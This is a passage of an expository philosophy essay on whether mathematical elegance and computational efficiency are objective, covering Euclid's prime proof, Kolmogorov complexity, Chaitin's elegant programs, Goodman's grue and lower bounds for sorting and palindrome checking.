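# Whether mathematical elegance and computational efficiency are objective and would be recognised by any intelligence

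## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

Mathematicians praise some proofs as elegant, and computer scientists rank procedures by how little time or memory they use. Philosophers have long disputed whether such judgements depend on the proofs and procedures themselves or only on the people judging them. Some hold that people discovered elegance and efficiency much as they discovered the prime numbers, and that any sufficiently capable mind, wherever it came from, would discover them too. Their opponents attribute at least the praise of elegance to the human brain or to mathematicians' shared training.

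### Euclid's proof

A standard example is the proof in Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, that the prime numbers never run out. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them all together and add 1:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Multiplying all the primes on a finite list and adding 1 gives a number N. Every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so some prime q divides N. But dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so q is not on the list, and no finite list contains every prime. N need not be prime itself. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, and neither of those primes is on the list.

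MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy's Apology* collects reviews of a 1940 essay by the English mathematician G. H. Hardy. One reviewer calls this proof "an unfailing source of delight for two thousand years". Everyone it delighted was human, and most of them learned mathematics in a tradition that goes back to Euclid. What would have to be true for a mind with no human history to find the proof elegant?

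To follow the proof, a mind would need whole numbers, division and enough reasoning to check each step. It could do all this and accept the theorem without finding the proof elegant. To find it elegant, the mind would also have to notice how much the argument proves from how little, and this would have to be a feature of the argument itself, beyond the pleasure that human brains happen to produce. For noticing it to affect what the mind does next, the mind would also have to value elegance, for instance by preferring this proof to a longer one.

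### Elegance, efficiency and optimisation

Mathematicians call a proof, definition or theory elegant when it achieves much with little. They dispute whether elegance is anything more than simplicity, but it is plainly different from truth. For example, 8712 is four times 2178, 9801 is nine times 1089, and, trivial cases apart, no other four-digit number is a multiple of its own reversal. Anyone could prove this by checking all nine thousand four-digit numbers, but Hardy thought it had little to appeal to a mathematician. Breitenbach and Rizza's *Introduction to Special Issue on Aesthetics in Mathematics* quotes the German mathematician Hermann Weyl as saying that when he had to choose between truth and beauty, he usually chose beauty.

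Elegance is also separate from usefulness. A table of tide times is very useful, but no one calls it elegant. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is considered elegant, but an engineer can ignore it without loss because every calculation needs only finitely many primes.

Elegance does not depend on pretty notation either. Euclid used nothing like the formula above; he treated numbers as lengths of line and let three primes, A, B and C, stand for a list of any length. PrimePages' *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)* explains that he could not have written "there are infinitely many primes", because the Greeks lacked the modern notion of infinity. He wrote instead that the primes are more than any assigned multitude of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Commentary on Euclid IX.20* says that the proof differs from a modern one in literary style but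 not in substance. So whatever readers admire in the proof has survived the change in notation. The Petersen graph, a network of ten points and fifteen lines, is a clearer example of beauty that is separate from presentation. Breitenbach and Rizza summarise a paper by the philosopher Irina Starikova, who observes that mathematicians find one drawing of this graph especially beautiful, and also respond to the graph apart from any drawing. The graph has more symmetries than any drawing can show.

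Computational efficiency is how little time, memory or energy a procedure uses to complete a given task. An elegant proof can give an inefficient procedure. Euclid's proof, for example, gives a method for finding new primes, because multiplying the primes found so far and adding 1 produces a number with only new prime factors. Starting with 2, this gives 2 + 1 = 3, then 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, then 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43. The next number is 1,807, which is 13 × 139, so 13 joins the list. The method always works in principle, but each step requires factoring a number, and the numbers soon become too large for any computer to factor. A duller method, crossing out the multiples of 2, then of 3, then of 5 and so on, lets an ordinary laptop list every prime below a million in well under a second.

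An optimisation principle is a rule that ranks alternatives by some quantity, such as length, time or energy, with either the least or the most ranked first. "Shortest proof first" and "fastest program first" are examples. Efficiency fits this pattern by definition once the task and the resource are fixed. Elegance fits it only if "much from little" can be measured, and no measure has won general acceptance. A ranking by either efficiency or elegance would still leave open why anyone should care about it.

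### Four meanings of "objective"

Participants in this debate use "objective" for at least four different things, and they often slide from one to another.

The main meaning of "objective", and the one used from here on, is independence from minds. Something is objective if it holds whatever any judge believes, feels or prefers. Things that minds have made can still be objective in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars, which creatures with minds design and build, but which go on existing whether or not anyone thinks about them. Similarly, someone had to think of a written proof, but no one's opinion changes how many lines it has.

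"Objective" can also mean unchanged under a change of description. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made such invariance the mark of an objective fact in his book *Invariances*. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he also listed public access and independence from belief and desire, but the review questions how these relate to invariance. The relation needs explaining, because a property can be independent of belief and desire without being invariant. One thousand has four digits in decimal notation and ten in binary, so the number of digits depends on the notation, though not on anyone's opinion. By contrast, eight divides one thousand exactly in every notation. *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (Dasgupta, 2025) gives an everyday example of the same kind as the digit count, in which whether the salt is to the right of the pepper depends on where one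 sits at the table, not on one's state of mind. A property can also be invariant but depend on belief and desire. A ten-pound note is worth more than a five-pound note in pounds, pence or euros, but neither would be worth anything if people stopped accepting them.

A third use of "objective" refers to agreement among all competent judges. This is better called intersubjective, since judges can share a response without responding to anything independent of them. Dasgupta describes a theory on which to be red is just to look red to typical humans in the right conditions. If the theory is correct, people with normal sight will agree about the colour of ripe tomatoes, but that colour will still depend on human eyes. A fact can be objective without producing agreement. The number of coins in Caesar's purse when he died was odd or even, but historians could agree on which only by luck. The word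 "competent" is also suspect. Breitenbach and Rizza quote the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, for whom mathematical beauty is a real feeling "that all true mathematicians recognise". Without a separate test for who counts as a true mathematician, anyone who fails to recognise the beauty is excluded, and the agreement is true by definition.

Finally, people sometimes call a standard objective when they mean that it binds an agent whatever the agent wants. In *Metaethics*, Sayre-McCord (2007) includes among the questions of moral philosophy how moral standards might give people reasons to follow them. Most facts don't bind anyone in this way. Two electrons repel each other, whoever is watching and in whatever units, and every physicist agrees about it, but this gives no one a reason to do anything until they want something that electrons affect. Conversely, a standard might bind every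 agent without being independent of agents. Dasgupta's example is the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that normative judgements are true because of what it is to be a free agent who acts on reasons. He would count such judgements as subjective, even though they would bind every agent.

Dasgupta also points out that people can invent a category and still have no say in what falls under it. In football, whether a striker is offside depends on where the players stand, whatever anyone on the pitch believes, but people invented the category so that they could play a game. If a logician defined elegance as having few steps in some formal system, whether a given proof was elegant would likewise be independent of opinion. It would not follow that a mind from elsewhere would draw the same line or have any use for it.

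### The argument in steps

With these meanings apart, the case for a universal sense of elegance and efficiency runs as follows.

1. The existence claim: elegance and computational efficiency are objective properties of proofs, theories and procedures.
2. The recognition claim: any sufficiently capable agent would detect those properties.
3. The valuation claim: an agent that detects those properties thereby has a reason to pursue them.
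4. Therefore convergence: capable agents that formed independently of one another will arrive at the same judgements of elegance and efficiency, and will come to value the same things.

The existence and recognition claims are enough for convergence in judgement. Convergence in values needs the valuation claim and a further assumption, which defenders tend to leave unstated, that capable agents act on the reasons they have. People don't always do so. Many have an excellent reason to exercise but don't.

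One can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. There may be facts about proofs that no mind will ever grasp, and a driver may recognise the quickest route but take the one along the coast. Nor does convergence prove the existence claim, since two species that evolved under similar pressures might share a taste for elegant proofs for much the same reason that they share a taste for sugar.

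The valuation claim also has a weak and a strong reading. Something has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Efficient procedures help with almost any goal that takes time or energy, so the claim that they have instrumental value is easy to accept. The claim that elegance has final value for every agent that can detect it is much more ambitious.

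Different evidence bears on each step. The evidence relevant to the existence claim is largely mathematical and concerns whether a ranking by shortness or speed stays the same when the language or machine changes. These results are primarily about invariance, so they support the existence claim only with further argument. Physics may also be relevant, if the laws of nature themselves minimise some quantity.

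Evidence on the recognition claim comes from studies of human judges. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) compared British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates, and found agreement both within and across the groups, whereas several earlier studies had found a good deal of disagreement. But the participants in the 2023 study were all humans who had studied mathematics. Extending its result to "any sufficiently capable agent" requires arguments about other kinds of mind, or observations of them.

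No survey or theorem settles the valuation claim, and the evidence on it is mostly philosophical argument, much of it borrowed from ethics. Weyl pursued beauty, but that does not show that a mind without his tastes would have any reason to do the same.

### Platonism and moral realism

Two established philosophical positions are close to the argument but are easily read as claiming more than they do. Mathematical platonism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) defines it, is the view that mathematical objects exist, are abstract (outside space and time, and without causes or effects), and are independent of intelligent agents and their language, thought and practices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Platonism* defines this independence as independence from the activities of all rational beings, which would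 cover beings from other planets.

Platonism fits well with the existence claim but does not entail it. Numbers could exist independently of minds even if the elegance of proofs about them depended entirely on the reader. Platonism does not include the recognition claim either. The Stanford entry treats platonism as a purely metaphysical view, which leaves open how minds come to know mathematical objects and whether they have any direct insight into them. A defender of objective elegance also need not be a platonist. Some philosophers hold that mathematical statements are objectively true or false but deny that mathematical objects exist.

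Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) starts with a weaker definition, that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true, and notes that only some accounts add independence from human thought. The comparison with elegance needs the stronger version. Defenders of the valuation claim are drawn to this comparison because moral facts, if there are any, seem to bear on what an agent should do. Sayre-McCord (2015), in another version of the same entry, reports that some philosophers think moral claims are tied to motivation in a way that other claims are not. If they are right, and "this proof is elegant" is one of those other claims, an agent could sincerely judge a proof elegant without being motivated by that judgement.

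### Who holds what

The belief in objective mathematical beauty goes back at least to Plato. In his dialogue *Philebus*, as Sa and colleagues recount, Socrates contrasts the relative beauty of animals and pictures with the eternal and absolute beauty of straight lines and circles. Hardy believed that mathematical reality lies outside us and that mathematicians observe it, and he named qualities that make a proof beautiful, including economy and unexpectedness. Sa and colleagues class him as a realist about beauty, along with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who spoke of a Book that contains the best proofs. Hardy also thought that appreciating such qualities in full takes considerable technical skill, so his version of the recognition claim covers only trained judges, not every intelligence.

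In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch grants that people learn part of what they find beautiful from their culture, but argues from the evolution of flowers that another part is objective. Nautilus, introducing an interview with him, reports that he believes the search for truth through testable hypotheses can improve everything indefinitely, including morality and aesthetics.

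Some opponents think that taste in proofs varies from person to person or follows social influence. Sa and colleagues discuss the finding that people come to like what they see often, which would favour famous proofs. They note that if such effects, together with conformity, could explain mathematicians' judgements, there would be no need to assume that beauty is objective.

Others accept that mathematicians agree but deny that they are agreeing about beauty. The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota thought that they feel enlightenment and mistakenly call it beauty, and the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that Hardy's criteria come down to features that help a proof to explain. The existence claim can still hold if one proof explains a theorem better than another for any reader, because elegance would then exist under another name. It does not hold if "explains better"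 means "fits what a human brain can hold in view at once".

Breitenbach and Rizza also describe a view, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, that judgements of mathematical beauty are based on the spontaneous reasoning that leads to mathematical knowledge. On that view, whether a mind with no human history would admire Euclid's proof depends on whether it could reach the theorem without reasoning in the same way.

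## Simplicity measured by the shortest description

If elegance means achieving much with little, one way to start measuring it is to measure the "little". The best-developed measure comes from computer science and counts the bits (0s and 1s) of instruction a computer needs to produce a given object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff was thinking about induction, Kolmogorov about information and Chaitin about randomness.

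### Kolmogorov complexity

The measure applies to strings, which are finite rows of 0s and 1s. Strings can encode texts, pictures and formal proofs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a fixed, finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a suitable program.

Let U be a universal machine, and write U(p) = x if U outputs the string x and then stops when it runs the program p. The Kolmogorov complexity of x on U is the length of the shortest such program:

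K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the number of bits in p.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that measuring simplicity by the shortest description leads to paradox if any description in ordinary language is allowed. An example is "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words". If such a number exists, this phrase describes it in thirteen words. To avoid the paradox, they admit only descriptions that a machine can turn into the object step by step. This restriction excludes little if the Church–Turing thesis is right, because a Turing machine can then carry out any procedure that follows definite rules.

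### Two strings of 1,000 bits

One 1,000-bit string, the alternating string, is 01 repeated 500 times. Another, the coin-flip string, records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A fair coin produces either string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but the shortest programs that print them have very different lengths.

In the programming language Python, the instruction print("01"*500) produces the alternating string. It has 15 characters, which is 120 bits at eight bits per character. A longer alternating string needs hardly any more bits, because only the number of repetitions changes, and writing down a number n takes about log₂ n bits.

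A program can always produce the coin-flip string by containing the whole string and printing it, which takes 1,000 bits plus a small overhead. A counting argument shows that a much shorter program is very unlikely to exist. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁷⁹ = 2⁹⁸⁰ − 1 programs shorter than 980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has a program shorter than 980 bits. The coin-flip string therefore almost certainly has a complexity of at least 980 bits, compared with at most 120 for the alternating string.

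A string can also have low complexity without looking orderly. The decimal digits of π look random, and Bédard calculates that coding the first ten billion of them one at a time takes 40 billion bits. But a sender could instead transmit a one-line formula for π and let the receiver's computer generate the digits. The measure therefore reflects structure that no one would notice by looking, which is one reason to take it seriously as an account of "much from little".

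### The invariance theorem

All of this used Python. A different language would give different lengths, so it might seem that Kolmogorov complexity describes the language as much as the string. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof takes a few lines. Let q be an interpreter for V on U, that is, a string of bits that makes U behave like V, so that U(qp) = V(p) for every program p. Now let p be the shortest program that makes V output x. Then qp makes U output x, and so

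K_U(x) ≤ |q| + |p| = K_V(x) + |q|

Similarly, an interpreter r for U on V gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |r|. So the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same bound holds for every string.

Bédard warns that some machines can simulate every other machine only by using far longer programs, a caveat many summaries omit. His example is a machine that accepts programs only as tallies, so the number 1,000 must be entered as a row of a thousand 1s. An n-bit program then becomes a row of at least 2ⁿ 1s, and no constant can bound the difference in length. The theorem holds for universal machines that can run another machine's programs unchanged once a fixed interpreter is placed in front of them, as ordinary programming languages can. From here on, "universal machine" means only a machine of this kind.

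Grünwald and Vitányi conclude from the theorem that the complexity of an object is "an objective attribute of the described object alone". But earlier in the same chapter they write that a statement such as K(a) = b, which assigns a specific complexity to a specific object, "is not very meaningful", because the value is fixed only up to a constant.

### A machine that reverses the ranking

It can obscure which of the two strings above is simpler. For example, a new machine could output the coin-flip string and stop whenever the first bit of its program is 0. If the first bit is 1, the machine would run the rest of the program as Python would.

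This rigged machine is universal, because it can run any Python program with a 1 in front. But its program for the coin-flip string is the single bit 0, while the alternating string needs a 1 followed by a Python program.

| | Python | Rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating string | at most 120 bits | at most 121 bits, and more than 1 |
| Coin-flip string | almost certainly 980 bits or more | 1 bit |

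Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the same construction for a string of a million coin flips.

The invariance theorem still holds for the rigged machine. The rigged machine needs one extra bit to behave like Python. Python needs an interpreter to behave like the rigged machine, and that interpreter must contain the coin-flip string, which takes about 1,000 bits. So c is about 1,000, which is large enough to account for the whole difference in description length between the two strings. The counting argument also still holds, because it applies only to a machine that someone chooses before tossing the coin, and the designer of the rigged machine had already seen the result.

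The same construction works for any finite object. Someone who preferred a hundred-page proof that there are infinitely many primes could encode it as a string and build a universal machine on which that string has complexity 1 and Euclid's proof has a higher complexity.

On every universal machine, the complexity of an alternating string of n bits grows roughly as log₂ n, while that of n coin flips almost certainly grows roughly as n. The alternating string is therefore simpler on every machine from some length onwards, but that length depends on the machine. A designer who built a million coin flips into the machine could keep the ranking reversed up to about a million bits. Bédard correctly regards the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings, but *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that it can be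 arbitrarily large, which matters for short strings. Any proof or theory that a person or an alien judges has a fixed length, and the theorem does not guarantee that this length is enough to make the constant irrelevant.

So the existence claim has only partial support. Once a machine is chosen, the complexity of a string on it does not depend on anyone's opinion, so it is objective in the main sense. But it changes with the machine, just as the number of digits in one thousand changes with the notation. Asvin G's *Computational Platonism* (2026) bases the objectivity of mathematics on the fact that a definite procedure, run on the same input, gives the same result on any physical system. This is a stronger invariance than program length has. The hundredth prime is 541 on the rigged machine too, but the shortest program for it may have a different length.

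Most researchers handle this by adopting a convention. *Law without law* (2017), for example, begins its definition of complexity by fixing an arbitrary universal machine of a certain type. This is harmless for theorems about long strings, but it doesn't help determine whether one particular proof is simpler than another.

### Chaitin's elegant programs

If everyone agrees on a machine, each string it can output has a definite shortest program. Could a capable mind always recognise that program?

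Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, treats a scientific theory as a program whose output is the data. He traces the idea to Gottfried Leibniz, who in 1686 imagined someone scattering ink spots at random on a sheet of paper. Some equation always passes through all the spots, so an equation counts as a law, rather than an accident, only if it is simple. Chaitin accordingly calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output.

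Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program produces the same output. This technical sense is broader than the one mathematicians use. A program that stores 1,000 coin flips and prints them may well be elegant by his definition, but no one would admire it. His definition does capture the absence of waste, which is one thing people praise in a proof. Chaitin notes in *The Limits of Mathematics* that every computational task has at least one elegant program, because program lengths are positive whole numbers and any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. There are infinitely many possible outputs, so there are infinitely many elegant programs.

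Chaitin then proves that no formal system can certify more than finitely many of them. A formal system here is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, from which a computer can list all the theorems one after another. Assume that all the theorems are true. The proof considers the following program, P:

1. List the theorems of the system one by one.
2. Ignore every theorem that is not of the form "program Q is elegant".
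3. When a theorem of that form turns up, check whether Q is larger than P.
4. If it is, run Q, output whatever Q outputs, and stop.

Suppose that P finds such a Q. Then P has the same output as Q but is smaller, so Q is not elegant. This contradicts the system's theorem that Q is elegant, since all the system's theorems are assumed to be true. Therefore P never finds such a Q, and no program larger than P can be proved elegant in this system.

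Most of P is the part that lists the theorems. If the smallest program for that job has N bits, and the instructions for searching and checking take another c bits, then P has N + c bits. There are only finitely many programs of at most N + c bits, so the system contains proofs of elegance for only finitely many programs. If N + c were 10,000, for instance, the system would contain no proof that any program of 10,001 bits is elegant, although some longer programs are. Chaitin has written out P in full in the programming language LISP, so the argument does not depend on an imaginary program.

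The proof turns the paradox about twenty words into a theorem. In Bédard's version for strings, for any formal system there is a number k such that all but finitely many strings have a complexity above k, yet no one can prove this in the system about even one of them. A string can be proved simple by giving a short program that produces it, but proving that it is not simple requires ruling out every short program, including those that run forever with no sign that they will.

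Elegance in Chaitin's sense is therefore a definite property that no one can recognise in general. For any program in a given language, a smaller one that does the same job either exists or doesn't, whatever anyone believes. But no mechanical procedure can decide this for every program. The obvious method is to run all the shorter programs for longer and longer, recording the shortest one so far that has produced the right output. The record eventually reaches the true minimum, but there is no general way to tell when, a situation that Barron and Cover, quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, describe as "You know, but you do not know you know". The uncertainty remains because a shorter program that is still running might yet produce the same output.

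Greater intelligence does not remove the limit. A quicker mind would find proofs sooner, but the same axioms would yield the same theorems. New axioms can help. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin observes that a single well-chosen axiom of N bits would be enough to determine which programs shorter than N bits are elegant. The axiom would state which of these programs runs longest before it stops. Anyone who knew this could run that program, count its steps, and run all the others for the same number of steps. Any program still running after that would never stop, and comparing the outputs of the rest would show which are elegant. The difficulty is knowing that the axiom is true. Kurt Gödel thought that mathematicians could find new axioms by perceiving mathematical reality directly. A mind with an unlimited ability to do this would escape Chaitin's limit, but no one has shown that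 any mind has that ability.

This counts only against the strongest form of the recognition claim, that a capable agent would recognise the shortest description of anything. It is easy to tell which of two programs is shorter, and a reader can see that Euclid's proof is shorter than another proof without knowing whether it is the shortest possible. When mathematicians admire a proof, they are usually comparing it with others they know.

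### Müller's search for natural machines

The obvious objection to the rigged machine is that its design already contains the string it is meant to describe briefly. Turning this objection into a rule would require measuring each machine's complexity, but the result depends on which machine is used for the measurement. The rigged machine takes about 1,000 bits to describe in Python. On the rigged machine, Python takes one bit to describe and the rigged machine itself takes none.

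Müller tried to avoid this circularity by comparing how easily machines can imitate one another. The rigged machine can easily imitate the ordinary one, but the reverse is hard. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. If so, one could weight each machine by how easily the others imitate it and then average over all of them, and the average would not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

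Müller's method is a random walk among universal machines, starting from any one of them. After reading one bit, a universal machine responds to further input as some machine would, so the walk moves to that machine. At least one of the two possible bits always leads to another universal machine, and if both do, a coin toss decides between them. From the rigged machine, only the bit 1 leads to a universal machine, which is the ordinary one. Returning requires about 1,000 particular bits in a row, which would almost never occur by chance. A walk between these two machines would therefore spend nearly all its time at the ordinary one. Müller hoped that the walk over all universal machines would likewise settle into a stationary distribution, in which each machine has a fixed probability that further steps leave unchanged. That probability would measure how natural the machine is.

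He then proved that there is no such distribution. The proof constructs an endless series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. At M₁ the walk reads one bit, at M₂ two bits and at M₃ three, and it moves to the next machine in the series unless all the bits it has just read are 0. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at M₁, then 3/4, then 7/8, and it approaches 1 so quickly that the chance of moving on every time is

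1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 29 per cent chance of never coming back. A stationary distribution would require it to keep coming back. Müller compares the series of machines to a computer virus because each one mostly imitates a slightly altered copy of itself.

A second proof explains the failure better. Any computable relabelling of strings, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s, can be applied to the output of every machine. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so a weighting that depends only on imitation must give a string and its relabelled version the same probability. But different relabellings can turn one string into infinitely many others. These would all share the same probability, which must be zero because the total cannot exceed 1. This applies to every string, so every string would have probability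 zero.

Müller found smaller families of machines that do have a stationary distribution. In one of them, a particular sequence of bits resets every machine to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning to it. But someone has to choose the sequence and the machine. Relabelling the outputs of such a family also produces another family with a stationary distribution, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

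From this Müller concludes that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence", by his method or any other. His theorems cover only his own method, and he supports the wider conclusion with the example of a box of gas. To assign a complexity to a state of the gas, a physicist has to code it as a string, which could list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. Two such codes differ by a relabelling, so a measure of complexity for strings can't determine the complexity of the gas until someone picks a code. The argument is persuasive as long as no code is better than any other. Someone with independent grounds for preferring one code could resist it, and philosophers were looking for such grounds well before Müller wrote.

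### Grue and natural properties

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he invented the predicate "grue". With 2100 as the cutoff, an object is grue if it is examined before 2100 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2100 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that an emerald not dug up until 2101 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

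Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler to define depends on which predicates a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date, while "green" needs none. Goodman showed that the reverse is true in a language that starts with "grue" and a second invented predicate, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone examines it before 2100 and it is blue, or if no one does and it is green. People who grew up with these predicates would define a green object as one that someone examines before 2100 and is grue, or that no one examines before then and is bleen. English and the grue language are related in the same way as two universal machines. A dictionary of fixed length is enough to translate between them, and speakers of each find their own predicates simpler.

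Goodman's own solution was that people should trust "green" because they have often used it successfully in past predictions, whereas no one has used "grue". This may describe human practice well, but it makes the preference depend on the history of human language, so it gives no reason to expect a mind with a different history to share it.

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis offered a solution that does not depend on history. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone calls them. Things that share a perfectly natural property, such as mass or electric charge, really resemble each other. The longer the definition another property needs in terms of these, the less natural it is. On this view, green is more natural than grue because its definition in these terms is shorter.

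Lewis also saw that the simplicity of theories means very little without a privileged vocabulary. For any theory, however messy, we can define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. "Everything is F" then states the whole theory in three words. The predicate plays the same role as the string stored in the rigged machine. Theodore Sider went further in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), arguing that even logical words such as "there is" can match the structure of reality better or worse. If the world has a preferred vocabulary that extends to the basic operations of computers, some universal machines would be objectively better than others, and the constant in the invariance theorem would no longer be a matter of choice.

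No one can check which vocabulary is privileged. Bas van Fraassen raised a version of this objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Two communities of scientists could have theories that predict exactly the same observations, each the simplest available in its own community's language. They could not determine by experiment whose predicates are the natural ones. Sider advises trusting the vocabulary of the most successful theories. But scientists judge success partly by simplicity, which they assess in the language they already use, so each community would follow his advice and keep its own predicates.

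A defender of natural properties can reply that facts don't have to be checkable. A large program can be elegant in Chaitin's sense although no one can prove it, and one language might be privileged although no one can establish which. So a privileged language could exist, but the reply gives no reason to think that every intelligence would recognise it. Two minds that began with different predicates would have equally good grounds for calling their own natural, and nothing they could observe would bring them to agree.

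## How far computational efficiency depends on the machine

Efficiency looks like a better candidate for objectivity than simplicity, because anyone can count the steps a procedure takes. But the count depends on what a machine can do in one step, much as the length of a program depends on the language. Changing the machine makes little difference to the number of steps for some tasks, but it probably makes other tasks practical that were not practical before.

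### Algorithms and problems

An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can follow step by step. Large inputs usually take longer than small ones, so computer scientists treat running time as a function of the size of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines the running time of a machine M as

t_M(n) = the largest number of basic steps that M takes on any input of size n

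Memory use has the same definition, except that it counts memory cells instead of steps. Both measure the worst case, so a procedure that is usually quick but occasionally very slow counts as slow.

The size of a number here means how many digits it has. Trial division looks for a number's factors by dividing it by every smaller number. Each extra digit multiplies the work by about ten, and a 400-digit number could take about 10⁴⁰⁰ divisions. Euclid's method finds the largest number that divides two given numbers exactly. It needs at most five divisions for each digit of the smaller number, so two 400-digit numbers take at most 2,000 divisions.

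Computer scientists mostly compare how fast running times grow with the input size n, and ignore constant factors. A running time is O(n²) if it stays below some fixed multiple of n² for all large n. One reason to ignore constants is that a Turing machine with a larger alphabet can pack several symbols into one and then do several steps' work in a single step. This cuts the running time by any chosen constant factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. A factor of ten between two running times can therefore come from the machines alone.

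A problem's difficulty is measured by the time or memory that the best possible algorithm for it needs, so it depends on every possible algorithm, including those no one has thought of. A new algorithm can show that a problem is easier than people believed, but only a proof can show that no better algorithm exists. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* credits Alan Cobham (1965) with the view that the relative difficulty of computing a function is an intrinsic property of the function. Intrinsic difficulty is easy to misjudge. According to Ladha, Luo and Tian's *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), Cobham himself gave testing whether a number is prime as his example of a problem that might be infeasible. In 2004 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published an algorithm for it whose running time grows only as a power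 of the number of digits.

### Sorting eight objects

Suppose someone has eight objects of different weights and a balance that shows which of two objects is heavier. How many weighings does it take to put the objects in order?

Eight objects can be in 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 orders. Each weighing has two possible results, so k weighings have at most 2ᵏ possible series of results. If two different orders produced the same series, the sorter would give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. So 2ᵏ must be at least 40,320, which means

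k ≥ log₂(8!) ≈ 15.3

No method can therefore guarantee to finish in fewer than 16 weighings. A method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 16, so 16 is the exact minimum for eight objects. The counting argument does not always give the exact minimum. For twelve objects it gives 29, but Mark Wells found by computer search in the 1960s that the minimum is 30.

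The argument applies to any mind, machine or animal that sorts by comparing two objects at a time, whatever it believes or enjoys. A sorter who guesses the right order can confirm it in seven weighings, but no sorter can rely on guessing correctly. For n objects, log₂(n!) grows roughly as n log n, and Peter Høyer, Jan Neerbek and Yaoyun Shi proved in 2001 that a quantum computer sorting by comparisons also needs at least on the order of n log n of them. Their bound has a smaller constant, so it does not establish the figure of 16 for quantum computers.

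The bound does depend on sorting by comparison, and radix sort avoids it by using a different operation. Take the numbers 52, 17, 31, 57, 12, 38, 91 and 33. Deal them into piles by their last digit and pick up the piles in order, keeping the order within each pile:

31, 91, 52, 12, 33, 17, 57, 38

Now deal them again by their first digit and pick them up in the same way:

12, 17, 31, 33, 38, 52, 57, 91

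The numbers are now in order, and no one has compared any two of them. This took sixteen placements, which saves nothing for eight numbers, but the method saves a lot for long lists. Sorting a million six-digit numbers this way takes six million placements, while sorting them by comparison takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case.

The counting argument also applies to radix sort. Reading a decimal digit has ten possible results instead of two, so the bound is weaker, at log₁₀(8!) ≈ 4.6, or at least five readings. Radix sort also needs objects with digits, so someone with unlabelled stones and a balance still needs 16 weighings. The minimum of 16 is therefore an objective fact about sorting by comparison, though an agent with other operations could agree with the proof and have no use for the number.

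### Palindromes on one tape and two

Like the permitted operation in the sorting example, the layout of a machine's memory can change how many steps a problem takes. A palindrome is a string that reads the same in both directions, such as 0110. A Turing machine with one tape reads one cell at a time, so the obvious way to check whether a string is a palindrome is to read the first symbol, move to the other end to check the last symbol, move back for the second symbol, and so on. This takes about n²/2 steps for a string of n symbols, or about 500,000 steps for a string of 1,000.

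A machine with two tapes can copy the string onto the second tape, move one head back to the start, and then read one copy forwards and the other backwards. This takes about 3n steps, or 3,000 for the same string.

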